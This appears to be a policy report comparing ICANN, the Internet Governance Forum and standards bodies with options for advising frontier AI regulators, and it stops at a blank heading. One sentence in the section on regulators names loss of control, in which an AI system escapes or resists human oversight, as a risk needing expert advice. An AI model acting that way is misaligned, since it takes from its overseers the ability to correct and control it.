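# Lessons from Multistakeholder Internet Governance for Advising on Frontier AI Risks

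## How ICANN, the Internet Governance Forum and the standards bodies work

Internet governance means deciding how the shared parts of the Internet run, including who may hold a domain name, which protocols computers use to exchange data, and what public policies apply across borders. Much of this work falls to a few organisations in which companies, governments, engineers and civil society groups all take part. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) dates from 1986 and writes most of the core protocols. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, has coordinated the domain name system since 1998. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the United Nations convenes, has met every year since 2006 to discuss policy.

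The record of these bodies is relevant to regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators need advice on the risks of these models, which the developers often know most about. One option is an advisory body that includes developers, outside experts, officials and civil society. Such a body might give timely and technically sound advice, but it might also serve mainly to make a decision look consulted or expert when the advice could never have changed it.

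### A definition and a disputed word

The usual definition of Internet governance comes from a UN working group. Governments at the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, disagreed about whether the existing institutions were fit to run the Internet, and asked the Secretary-General to appoint a group to study the matter. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, who took part as equals and in a personal capacity. It defined Internet governance as the development and application, by those three sectors "in their respective roles", of the shared principles, norms, rules, decision procedures and programmes that shape how the Internet evolves and how people use it. It said this covers much more than names and addresses, and its list of issues included spam, cybercrime and the price that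 poor countries pay for international connections.

The World Summit on the Information Society adopted the definition in Tunis, and governments reaffirmed it in December 2025 in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. But the phrase "in their respective roles" obscures a disagreement about who has final authority. Immediately after the definition, the Tunis Agenda calls authority over Internet-related public policy "the sovereign right of States", while giving companies and civil society an "important role".

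A multistakeholder body is one in which companies, governments, technical experts and civil society take part in their own right, not only through states. It is usually contrasted with an intergovernmental body such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which member states decide. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Milton Mueller, a scholar of Internet governance, pointed out that the founders of the IETF and ICANN never used the word "multistakeholder". At ICANN's founding they often spoke of "privatization". People in the IETF represented only themselves, so strictly speaking it has no stakeholder groups. Mueller traces the word to UN summits of the 1990s, which were beginning to admit civil society. Internet engineers and their allies adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when they had to defend their institutions to diplomats.

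Mueller's complaint is about more than history, because any organisation can call itself multistakeholder by inviting many people, whether it only consults them or gives them a fixed share in the decision. The Internet bodies differ greatly on this point.

### ICANN

Every domain name ends in a top-level domain such as .org or .fr, and computers find those domains through a single master list, the root zone. ICANN coordinates what goes into that list and how Internet addresses are allocated at the highest level. It also develops policy for the generic domains (.com, .org and many newer ones), but not for the country domains. Its hold over the industry comes from enforceable agreements with the companies that run generic domains, called registries, and those that sell names in them, called registrars. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) bar it from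 regulating the content that websites carry and state that it "does not hold any governmentally authorized regulatory authority".

Policy for generic domains starts in a council with seats for registries, registrars, commercial users (among them trademark owners and Internet service providers) and non-commercial users. The registries and registrars are the companies that the policy will bind. Separate organisations handle the country domains and the address registries. A Board of sixteen voting directors sits above all these bodies. A nominating committee picks eight directors, the three policy-making organisations pick two each, the community of individual Internet users picks one, and the president of ICANN holds the last seat. No official of a national government may be a director. Directors must act for ICANN as a whole and not for whoever nominated them, and they may not vote where they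 have a direct and material financial interest. Before the Board adopts a policy that substantially affects outsiders, it must give at least 21 days' notice and take comments. Afterwards it must publish its reasons and each director's vote.

Governments advise ICANN's Board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which any national government may join. If the Board departs from the GAC's advice, it must tell the committee why. If the GAC adopted the advice without a formal objection from any member, the Board can reject it only with the votes of at least 60% of directors (ten of sixteen), and the two sides must then try in good faith to find a solution that both can accept. If they find none, the Board must give written reasons, but its decision stands, so governments have no veto.

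The body nearest to a technical adviser is the Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), which continually assesses threats to the naming and addressing systems, recommends audits, and advises the Board and the wider ICANN community. The Board appoints its members for three-year terms, renewable without limit, and can remove them on the committee's recommendation or after consulting it. SSAC has no enforcement power, but it appoints a non-voting liaison who attends Board meetings, joins the discussion and reads the directors' papers under conditions the Board sets. According to ICANN's guide to the Board, the GAC, the committee for the root servers and the IETF each appoint a liaison too. The Board must respond "in a timely manner" to formal advice from any advisory committee and explain what it did and why, though the bylaws don't specify a number of days. The 60% threshold applies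 only to rejecting governments' advice, so the Board can reject its security experts' advice by an ordinary majority if it gives reasons.

Until 2016, the US government was one of the bodies that could overrule ICANN's Board. ICANN kept the root zone and other central registries (the "IANA functions") under a contract with the Department of Commerce. A 1998 US policy paper had set a deadline of September 2000 for ending the government's role, and Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, describes the sixteen years that followed as rough. In 2002 ICANN's president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. In 2005 the Working Group on Internet Governance listed as a problem the fact that only one government had a part in authorising changes to the root zone. Mueller credits the eventual change to a fight in 2012 over whether a telecommunications treaty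 should extend state power over the Internet, and to Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance in 2013. Together these events left the United States opposing government control of the Internet in UN forums while exercising a good deal of it itself.

In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced the conditions for a handover and asked ICANN to convene its community to design a replacement. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, when ICANN (2016) announced that stewardship had passed to the private sector. The replacement is an association under California law called the Empowered Community. Its five members are the three policy-making organisations, the committee for individual users and the GAC; SSAC is not a member. If enough of them agree to meet the set threshold, they can remove a director, recall the whole Board except the president, reject a budget or strategic plan, or take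 ICANN to court. The most important bylaws cannot change without their approval. To keep governments from counting twice, one clause removes the GAC's vote on any community challenge to how the Board carries out a decision in which unanimous GAC advice was a material factor.

Most of this machinery's work is routine. In July 2026 the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified changes to the bylaws on monitoring and reviewing the IANA functions, and listed four of the five members, all except the GAC, as having approved them. ICANN also remains subject to ordinary law. One of Mueller's examples is the European Union's NIS 2 cybersecurity rules, which apply to registries and registrars regardless of ICANN's policies.

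### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF makes no decisions, by design. The 2005 working group proposed it because governments, companies and civil society had no global place to discuss Internet policy together. The World Summit on the Information Society then gave the new forum a mandate to discuss policy issues, exchange information and good practice, spot emerging problems and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under the same text, the IGF is a "non-binding process" with no oversight function and no part in technical operations. Participants remain free to act as before, so nobody needs a power to overrule it.

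The Internet Governance Forum has a Multistakeholder Advisory Group. The UN Secretary-General appoints its members after considering nominations from each community, and they serve in a personal capacity. The Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026* (2026) lists 40 members: 13 from governments and nine each from the technical community, civil society and the private sector. The group advises the Secretary-General on the programme and schedule of the Forum's annual meeting, not on how to govern the Internet, according to the Forum's *IGF MAG Renewal 2026*. The 2026 meeting is in Nairobi in December. The group also chooses topics for work between meetings. The Forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026* reports that the group reviewed more than 60 proposals for 2026 and approved four policy networks, including one on artificial intelligence.

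The Internet Governance Forum operated for its first two decades under a temporary mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution making the forum permanent. The resolution notes that more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around it, and calls on UN bodies to take its outcomes into account. Any effect the forum has on policy comes through people who attend and then act elsewhere.

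### The IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium

A protocol is a specification precise enough that machines from different makers can exchange data by following it. The IETF maintains most of the protocols the Internet depends on, including those for moving packets of data, looking up names, fetching web pages and encrypting connections. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how the IETF works as part of a comparison with the newer protocols for AI agents. The IETF has no members and reserves no seats for governments, and anyone may join a working group. People take part as individuals, although technology companies pay staff to contribute full-time.

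In Internet Engineering Task Force working groups, the chair judges whether there is rough consensus instead of holding a formal vote, often after asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The group has to address every objection, but once it has answered one properly, it can proceed without the objector's agreement. The Internet Engineering Steering Group gives final approval to finished drafts, and the Internet Architecture Board oversees long-term technical direction. A participant who thinks a chair has judged wrongly can appeal to the Steering Group and then to the Board.

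Each year the IETF randomly selects ten people from contributors who qualify, for instance by having attended three of the last five meetings, and this committee appoints the leadership. If twenty qualified participants sign a petition, another committee forms in the same way and can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority. Formally, then, the leaders answer to the IETF's contributors rather than to any company or state.

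Nobody has to use the standards the IETF produces. In 1992 the engineer David Clark described its approach as "rough consensus and running code". A proposal should come with a working implementation, and it succeeds if others choose to adopt it. In the 1980s the official standards organisations designed a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection, through national delegations. The European Community and large vendors such as IBM backed it. The organisations aimed to complete the specification before anyone had built it, and the need to reconcile so many interests made the result too complicated to implement easily. By the early 1990s, Bucknall and colleagues relate, many of the committees working on it were corresponding by email that ran on the protocols they hoped to replace. Once everyone uses a protocol, however, whoever can change its specification has power over the whole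 system without any formal authority.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, does similar work for web technologies such as page styling and accessibility. The main difference is that it has members, mostly organisations that pay a fee and each send a representative to an advisory committee. It too works by consensus, and an internal council rules on formal objections to drafts. It calls its standards "Recommendations", and the makers of web browsers can ignore them. In 2019 the consortium acknowledged this for its most important standard, HTML, the language of web pages, and left its development to a group that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla steer.

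### Rules, standards and advice

An "ICANN for AI" and an "IETF for AI" would do different jobs, and neither would mainly advise regulators. The differences are easiest to see in what happens to someone who ignores each body's output.

| Output | Internet example | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | ICANN policy for registries and registrars | ICANN can enforce the contract |
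| Standard | An IETF protocol or a W3C Recommendation | No penalty, but the product may not work with others |
| Advice | SSAC or GAC advice to the ICANN Board | The decision stands, and the Board owes an explanation |

An output can move from one category to another. A government can make a standard compulsory, as the United States did when it required federal websites to use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. Bucknall and colleagues credit that requirement, among other steps, with spreading HTTPS. ICANN's Board can also turn security advice into policy. In each case, someone with authority over the matter has to act, because the engineers and advisers can't take these steps themselves.

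A regulator of frontier AI is in a similar position to the ICANN Board. It has legal powers, or access to models by agreement, but may lack knowledge. ICANN's advisory committees are therefore the direct precedent, though a slightly awkward one for anyone who wants to copy the multistakeholder model, because ICANN mixes stakeholders when it makes policy but, at least on paper, separates them when it takes advice. The Governmental Advisory Committee contains only governments. The Board selects the experts on the Security and Stability Advisory Committee, and the bylaws reserve no seats on it for industry or civil society. Individual users have a third committee of their own. The policy and standards work is still useful evidence about how companies behave in an open process, or how long consensus takes. It is weaker evidence about advice, because people fight harder over a text that will bind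 them.

### Who regulates frontier AI, and what they need to know

A frontier AI regulator is a public authority that has powers over frontier models or that receives them from developers for testing before release. In late 2026 the European Commission is the clearest case. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The United States has no federal statute that licenses frontier models, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them by agreement with developers, and California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models but has no statutory power to stop a release. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among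 governments and other stakeholders, both noted in the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, but neither regulates anybody. These authorities need advice on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, on the risk of a loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or resists human oversight, and on whether a developer's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. When something goes wrong, they also need an account of the incident and advice on how to respond.

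### Five yardsticks

Whether a multistakeholder body could supply such advice depends on its legitimacy, resistance to capture, expertise, speed and influence. ICANN's bylaws include three of these as aims, committing it to "well-informed decisions based on expert advice", to "avoiding capture", and to working at a speed that meets the needs of the Internet community "where practicable".

Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a body has a right to its role and exercises it properly. Researchers can measure this belief by asking people, as they have done in surveys on ICANN. Legitimacy differs from openness because most of the people affected by a mailing list that anyone can join may still feel that it doesn't concern them or that it belongs to someone else.

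Capture here means the steady steering of a body's outcomes toward the interests of a party the body is supposed to check. That party can be a company or a government. A company that wins one argument on the merits has not captured the body, because capture requires sustained influence. Having a seat is not proof of capture either, so the registries' place in ICANN's policy council does not by itself show capture.

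Expertise is the technical soundness of the advice. It depends on who the advisers are and what information they can see, so even a first-rate panel will give weaker advice if it has only a developer's press release to work from. Speed is how quickly a question gets a usable answer, relative to the time the decision-maker has. A correct assessment of a model that arrives three months after its release is too late for the decision it was meant to inform, though it may still help with the next one.

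These aims can conflict. Adding seats may increase legitimacy but slow decisions, and the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that sell them. ICANN's bylaws acknowledge that "perfect fidelity to all Core Values simultaneously" will sometimes be impossible.

Finally, influence means that the decision-maker did something different because of the advice. It is the hardest of the five to observe, since a regulator that follows its advisers may have planned to do the same thing anyway. ICANN partly addresses this problem for advice from governments. When the Board passes a resolution that agrees with unanimous GAC advice, it must determine whether the advice was "a material factor" and, if it was, say so in the resolution. This is the Board's own account, but others can compare it with what the Board was planning beforehand. Without some such record, outsiders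 would find it hard to tell whether advice changed a decision or was only used to justify it.

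## Three views on using this model for frontier AI

People who work in Internet governance and AI policy disagree about whether regulators of frontier AI should take advice from a multistakeholder body. Some want to apply the Internet model to AI. Others think the model mainly lends legitimacy to decisions already made. A third group wants independent experts or state evaluators to assess the risks, with stakeholders consulted separately. Most of these writers were discussing the United Nations or AI governance in general, so applying their arguments to a regulator's advisers requires extrapolation.

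### Carrying the model over

Advocates of the Internet model say that people have spent more than twenty years learning how to run multistakeholder bodies, and that newcomers to AI policy mostly ignore what they learned. Konstantinos Komaitis, an Internet policy expert, titled a November 2023 piece *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*.

A fuller version came out in July 2026, a week before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) compare the Dialogue with the World Summit on the Information Society. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, a multistakeholder body on human rights and technology. They credit the World Summit with bringing in civil society, technologists, companies and youth groups when national governments still made most of the policy. They also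 say it gave poorer countries a reason to take part by tying digital policy to development. By contrast, officials from rich countries and technology companies dominated the first AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

Pielemeier and colleagues also praise the World Summit for not seeking a global treaty or trying to bring standard-setting under the UN. The summit set up the Internet Governance Forum as a place to talk, and they want the UN's AI dialogue to build on that forum's network of national meetings and working groups instead of starting afresh. But they say that learning from the Internet does not mean "rote repetition". They concede that the World Summit produced few tangible results and had no good way to hold anyone to account, so they want the AI dialogue to obtain commitments from every sector and track them in public.

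These advocates know that a seat can bring little influence. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which governments increasingly invite civil society to speak at AI summits but keep it out of setting the agenda. India opened its February 2026 summit to the public and included civil society sessions in the programme, but did not admit civil society on the day the Prime Minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues propose a defined process for feeding what participants say into what the organisers decide, and they draw examples from the World Summit, the IGF and NETmundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil.

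Some writers go further and treat ICANN itself as a success worth copying. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and derived principles for doing it well. Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, finds several of these principles in ICANN. Its constituencies have defined roles, and the people affected by its rules help write them. Open meetings and regular reviews provide monitoring, and sanctions range from community pressure to removal of the Board. Harré sees the accountability mechanisms that replaced US oversight in 2016 as a sign that ICANN can adapt. He expects AI governance with many centres of authority to resist capture because "dispersed veto points raise the cost of centralised manipulation". His evidence comes more from ICANN's structure than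 from its decisions in particular cases.

The Global Commission on Internet Governance included the same expectation in its definition of the model. Under that definition, quoted in Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance*, affected stakeholders can take part if they want to, but "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* credits the move from US control to stakeholder governance with largely shielding the Internet from geopolitical pressure.

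Some engineers and company leaders also see Internet governance as a model for AI. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the Internet's basic protocols who now works at Google, argue that neutral management of names and addresses created the trust that let the Internet spread. They argue that AI needs an "IETF for AI" and neutral registries for things like model and agent identifiers. In a July 2024 op-ed previewed in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model for AI and ICANN as "another potential model." He wanted the United States to lead the coalition.

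These arguments give a regulator reason to consult several groups. Developers know their models, outside researchers know how to test them, and the people who use a system or live with its effects notice harms that neither group looked for. If all of them take part and none can control the result, the advice should be better informed and more people should accept it.

### Cover for decisions made elsewhere

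Sophia Bekele bases her objection on what happened to people who challenged ICANN. She founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run the .africa domain. She took her dispute through ICANN's Independent Review Process, in which an outside panel decides whether the Board broke its own bylaws. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, 2026), she counts more than a dozen such cases since ICANN opened applications for new domains in 2012. Hers succeeded, but she writes that when she went on to court, a rule against contradicting an earlier legal position kept her evidence of staff misconduct from reaching a trial. Another claimant, Dot Registry, won $235,000 in fees but did not get the domains .inc, .llc and .llp. The registrar Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts it had challenged did not change. A case over .persiangulf ran for eleven years and cost more than $274,000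 in panel fees before anyone noticed that the claimant had ceased to exist as a company in 2018.

Bekele was a party to one of these disputes, so her account gives one side of it. Her main point is that a claimant could win and get nothing, which she says was by design. She also alleges that ICANN advised the African Union to oppose her application through the Governmental Advisory Committee. If so, a government-backed rival used an advisory channel to beat a private applicant.

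Geoff Huston comes to a similar conclusion from inside the technical community. He is chief scientist at APNIC, which allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, though he writes for himself. In *Internet Governance* (Huston, 2025), he says that US recognition of the industry's self-government was for many years "more like an insubstantive veneer", because the Commerce Department kept its oversight of the root zone in the background. His larger complaint is that where private and public interests differ, "corporate self-interest necessarily wins", and only rules with penalties will restrain it. He writes that the attempt to enlist private firms as guardians of the public interest "has failed, again", and compares the Internet with AT&T's bargain in the early twentieth century. AT&T got a telephone monopoly in return for a promise to act in the public interest and, by his account,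 began exploiting it about a decade later.

Huston does credit the IGF with helping people understand that the Internet had become a set of intertwined markets that no single telephone company controlled. He argues against relying on cooperation in place of regulation, so his argument applies less directly to a regulator that has legal powers and wants advice on how to use them.

In *Multi-Stakeholder Governance* (Gleckman, 2016), Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, separates consultation, in which a mixed group offers its knowledge to governments, from governance, in which the group takes over the problem. He worries much more about governance, but his questions about who chooses the participants, who pays, and who defines the problem apply to any advisory body. He says that sponsors tend to pick people who are likely to agree with them, and that whoever frames the issue can narrow the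 possible answers before discussion starts.

By 2020 Gleckman had become more critical of consultation too. In *Rethinking MSIs*, a post for Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, he lists advisory committees, online comment periods and non-voting statements as forms of participation with no necessary connection to power. Even people with a vote need time, money and technical knowledge to use it, and corporate members have more of all three. The language of inclusion, he writes, may be a "linguistic cloak" for giving companies a permanent place in global policy. Together, his two essays suggest a dilemma for the designer of an advisory body, because members without power lend their names to decisions they can't affect, but any power they are given is likely to be used by the best-resourced among them. Bot Populi's *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise?* makes the second criticism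 more bluntly, saying that multistakeholder policy-making since the World Summit has deepened companies' capture of decisions at the UN.

In *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020), Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist who has taken part in Internet governance for many years, identifies three promises that supporters make: wider representation, more democratic policy-making and better results. She reports that most case studies, many of them from environmental policy, found disappointing outcomes, yet the approach kept spreading. She attributes this to people judging it by its aspirations. ICANN's formal policy process has at least fifteen steps and is open to wide participation, but the Board makes the final decision, on advice from staff whom Hofmann calls "a very influential but informal filter". At the IGF, participants did not even agree on what would count as an outcome,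 and as of 2020 she knew of no empirical study of the forum's impact.

*Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (Hofmann, 2016) describes the multistakeholder model as a fiction that changes behaviour, because people who believe in it work hard to make it true. ICANN's stakeholders have used the model's democratic ideals to demand more accountability from the Board. Hofmann doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deception or call for scrapping the model. On her account, a body can provide cover without anyone intending it, because everyone attends to the fairness of the process and few people ask what came out of it.

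### Independent experts, with stakeholders consulted separately

Proponents of scientific panels for AI want to separate finding out what the risks are from hearing what people want done about them, two jobs that a multistakeholder body combines. In an early proposal, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called for an international body on AI safety that would be "independent of opinion and commercial bias". The body would still recruit people from companies, governments and civil society for their expertise.

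Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the most developed argument in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, based on a July 2024 expert workshop. They think no single institution can meet all the demands on it. An institution needs many participants to be accepted globally, but adding participants slows its work and makes its purpose less clear. A report that interests every country has to cover many topics and may lose coherence. Insisting on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold.

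Pouget and colleagues propose two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments help write the conclusions, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). There, 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. A separate body, "primarily led by independent scientists", would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Pouget and colleagues name the network of national AI safety institutes as one possible host, which would put state evaluators in the same position.

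They say that scientific rigour alone does not make governments accept a finding, and that drafting with policymakers helps to win acceptance. Joint drafting can also dilute the text, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions because governments needed a compromise. They therefore want to keep the two processes coordinated but separate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes splitting the work within one panel, with experts drafting the annual report and a separate council adding dissenting footnotes.

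The position depends on whether the experts are independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, say that the panel's value comes from its independence from both states and industry, and that without it the panel would be hard to tell apart from the interest groups around it. The panel's first report fell short of their standard because it named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, included no declarations of members' interests, and smoothed over disagreement among forty experts with a note that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues found no evidence of capture. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules for when members must step aside, and pooled funding that ties no donor to a particular piece of work. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

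The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the European Commission for an even stricter rule, which would allow no conflicts of interest on the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (ICCL, 2024), it warned that AI companies had invested heavily in universities, so an academic post does not prove independence. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* shows how such a panel could also consult others. The experts would write the alerts that help the Commission decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, but they would have to consult civil society, academia and industry first.

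Some organisations object to keeping stakeholders off the scientific body. ECNL (2025), a European organisation for civil society law, wanted balanced stakeholder representation on the UN panel and asked the UN to count knowledge of human rights, labour and the environment as expertise. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted members who could speak for "pro-innovation approaches". Both organisations treat the choice of experts as a decision about whose concerns will count, so a regulator that gives the work to scientists would probably still face an argument about appointments. It's also possible to want both an independent scientific body and stakeholder participation. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* praised a UN draft that combined an independent committee to help oversee the choice of scientists with a fully multistakeholder dialogue.

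### Charles Mok and the limits of the comparison

Charles Mok doesn't belong fully to any of these camps. He is a research scholar at Stanford, a trustee of the Internet Society and a member of the committee that nominates ICANN directors. In early 2026 Chris McElroy, who had taken part in several Internet governance working groups, posted a list of questions in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* (CircleID, 2026). He asked, for instance, whether engineers could adopt "rough consensus and running code" in a field where running code can do immediate harm to society. Mok answered in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, 2026). He thinks Internet governance works "to a large extent", but attributes this to conditions that AI lacks.

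One difference is that internet governance centres on a unique resource, the root zone, which everyone has to share. Nothing comparable holds AI together. People reach a model through an app or a web address, and most users and governments want more models to choose from. Mark Datysgeld, commenting on McElroy's questions, pointed out that the single root also made capture feasible, since whoever controlled it controlled something everybody needed. People who dislike a policy on language models can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), retrain them and run them elsewhere.

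Datysgeld's point fits models with public weights better than frontier models that a developer keeps on its own servers. The missing root also affects whether developers would take part in an advisory body. Registries and registrars have a strong reason to take part in ICANN because they depend on their contracts with it, whereas an AI developer needs nothing from an advisory panel unless the law or the regulator gives it a reason.

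Funding is another difference. ICANN gets recurring income because registries and registrars can charge for each name, and Mok notes that this income also pays for open participation and for training people to take part. An AI advisory body would have nothing similar to sell, so the regulator, the developers or a donor would have to pay for it. This again raises Gleckman's question about who funds the group.

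ICANN also began with a government that wanted to hand over control. In the 1990s the United States meant to "spin off" the administration of names and addresses, as Mok puts it. He sees no such wish today. He thinks companies now use US policy to capture government, the Chinese government uses policy to capture companies, and civil society has little voice in either country. This is a serious obstacle to an ICANN for AI, but a smaller one to an advisory body, because the regulator would keep its powers and only have to commit to listening and replying. Still, a government set on winning a race may be reluctant to make even that commitment.

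Finally, the Internet's founders shared the aim of "one world, one Internet", while Mok doubts that any sane person wants one AI. People associate "Internet sovereignty" with shutdowns, but many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy and languages. On a mailing list about core Internet values, Hadia Elminiawi (2026) wrote that the Internet's values concern connectivity and architecture, while those emerging for AI concern ethics and social impact. Such differences weaken the case for one global body more than the case for a national regulator with its own advisers. Milton Mueller goes further than Mok. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2025), he doubts that many proposals to "govern AI" are feasible and warns that some would centralise power to an extraordinary degree.

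The one thing Mok still wants to take from the Internet's experience is the sharing of power beyond large companies and large governments, though he admits that he doesn't know how to achieve it. Bekele wrote her article in reply to him, believing that he was offering ICANN as a template. In a comment on 7 March 2026, he answered that "ICANN cannot be a model for AI governance" and that he had only meant that AI governance should become more multistakeholder. Bekele defended her reading with a passage that calls ICANN "another potential model", from a July 2024 LinkedIn post that she attributed to Mok. The passage's first sentence is identical to one that Axios quoted that month from Altman's op-ed. Mok was probably quoting Altman, so the passage is weak evidence of his own view.

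Mok and Bekele both think ICANN's mandate is too narrow for AI, and both want people outside governments and companies to have a real say. They disagree about the value of ICANN's accountability. Mok calls it flawed but not performative, though he says that on his most cynical days he might accept "decorative" as a description of civil society's role there. He defends ICANN on the grounds that it included civil society from the beginning, whereas AI governance did not. Bekele thinks inclusion means little without a remedy. She wants a forum that can examine the conduct of staff as well as Board decisions, safeguards against procedural rules that shut evidence out, a lasting public record, and a role for the Global South in writing the rules.

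### Five questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations about legitimacy, capture, expertise, speed and influence. Few of their proponents made formal predictions, so some entries in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Carry the model over | Mainly cover | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do those affected accept the advice? | Yes, if they help to set the agenda | Insiders do, whatever the results; outsiders have little reason to | Yes, if experts write it and a separate process consults |
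| Does one interest steer the outcome? | Rarely, because others can block it | Usually the party with the most money and staff | Yes, if interested parties hold seats; much less under strict conflict rules |
| Is the technical advice sound? | Yes, because more kinds of knowledge go into it | Often not, because other members can't check what companies tell them | More so from scientists than from a negotiated text |
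| Does it arrive in time? | Yes, if a standing network already exists | No, because procedure becomes the point | Yes from a small panel; each added group slows it |
| Do decision-makers change course? | Yes, if someone tracks their commitments | Not where powerful interests stand to lose | Yes, if they trust the panel and have a stake in its work |

If surveys found that people trust open bodies no more than closed ones, that would count against the Internet model on acceptance. Hofmann thinks belief in the model survives disappointing results, so her account would be weaker if people's trust rose and fell with a body's results. Pouget and colleagues already concede that expert panels have a weakness on acceptance, so the test for panels is whether consulting people separately makes up for it.

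Evidence on capture would have to come from outcomes, since all sides agree that companies take part. If one industry kept winning in a body where others could block it, that would undermine Harré's argument about dispersed vetoes. Repeated losses for the richest participants on matters they cared about would do just as much to undermine Gleckman's and Huston's arguments. The case for expert panels would be weaker if members without a declared conflict of interest favoured industry as often as members with one.

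The critics have written least about technical quality. Gleckman remarks that participants have unequal technical knowledge, which implies that non-corporate members will struggle to correct a company's claims. A record of outsiders catching serious errors would be evidence against this. It would also support the Internet model if those outsiders took part because the process was open, but if they were hand-picked specialists, it would support the case for experts instead.

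Advocates of the Internet model promise less about speed than about its other benefits. Pielemeier and colleagues recommend using existing networks rather than creating new ones, which suggests that a standing body should answer faster than one that must first organise itself. Long delays in mature bodies would count against this. Such delays would fit both Hofmann's account of process as an end in itself and the claim by Pouget and colleagues that inclusion takes time. Separating these explanations would require comparing mature bodies with small expert committees. If the small committees were just as slow, the number of participants could not be the main cause.

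The claim that advice only provides cover for decision-makers needs a test it could fail, because a determined critic can otherwise explain away any result. Reasonable counterevidence would be a case in which a decision-maker publicly committed to a course, received advice against it, and changed course even though doing so harmed its own interests or those of a powerful company. A handful of such cases would refute the strong claim that advice never matters, but not the weaker claim that it seldom does. The other two views would be weakened by a record of sound, timely advice that decision-makers acknowledged but did not act on.

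## Who takes part and who accepts the result

Advocates of the Internet model expect people to accept advice more readily when they, or others like them, helped write it. Researchers can test this by surveying people, but no survey can settle the moral question of whether people ought to accept the advice. Political scientists call a body sociologically legitimate when people believe they should accept its advice, and normatively legitimate when they actually should. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. People may trust a body dominated by a few rich companies because they haven't noticed the dominance, or ignore a scrupulously fair one because they have never heard of it.

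Both senses matter to a regulator. According to *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), people who believe in an institution are readier to take part in it, supply its resources and follow its policies. Without that belief, the institution has to rely more on manipulation or coercion, and an advisory body cannot coerce anyone. But the institution also has to be fair, whether or not people believe in it. If the people who would bear the risk of a dangerous model could not make themselves heard, the regulator would have wronged them even if nobody complained.

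People can also believe in a body for different reasons. Some care mainly about the process, such as whether they got a hearing and whether the chair was impartial. Others care about results, and will accept a closed process if it keeps producing good answers. This affects how a regulator should spend its money. More seats and more consultation may win over people who care about process, but stronger staff and better access to models would do more for those who care about results.

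### Confidence in ICANN

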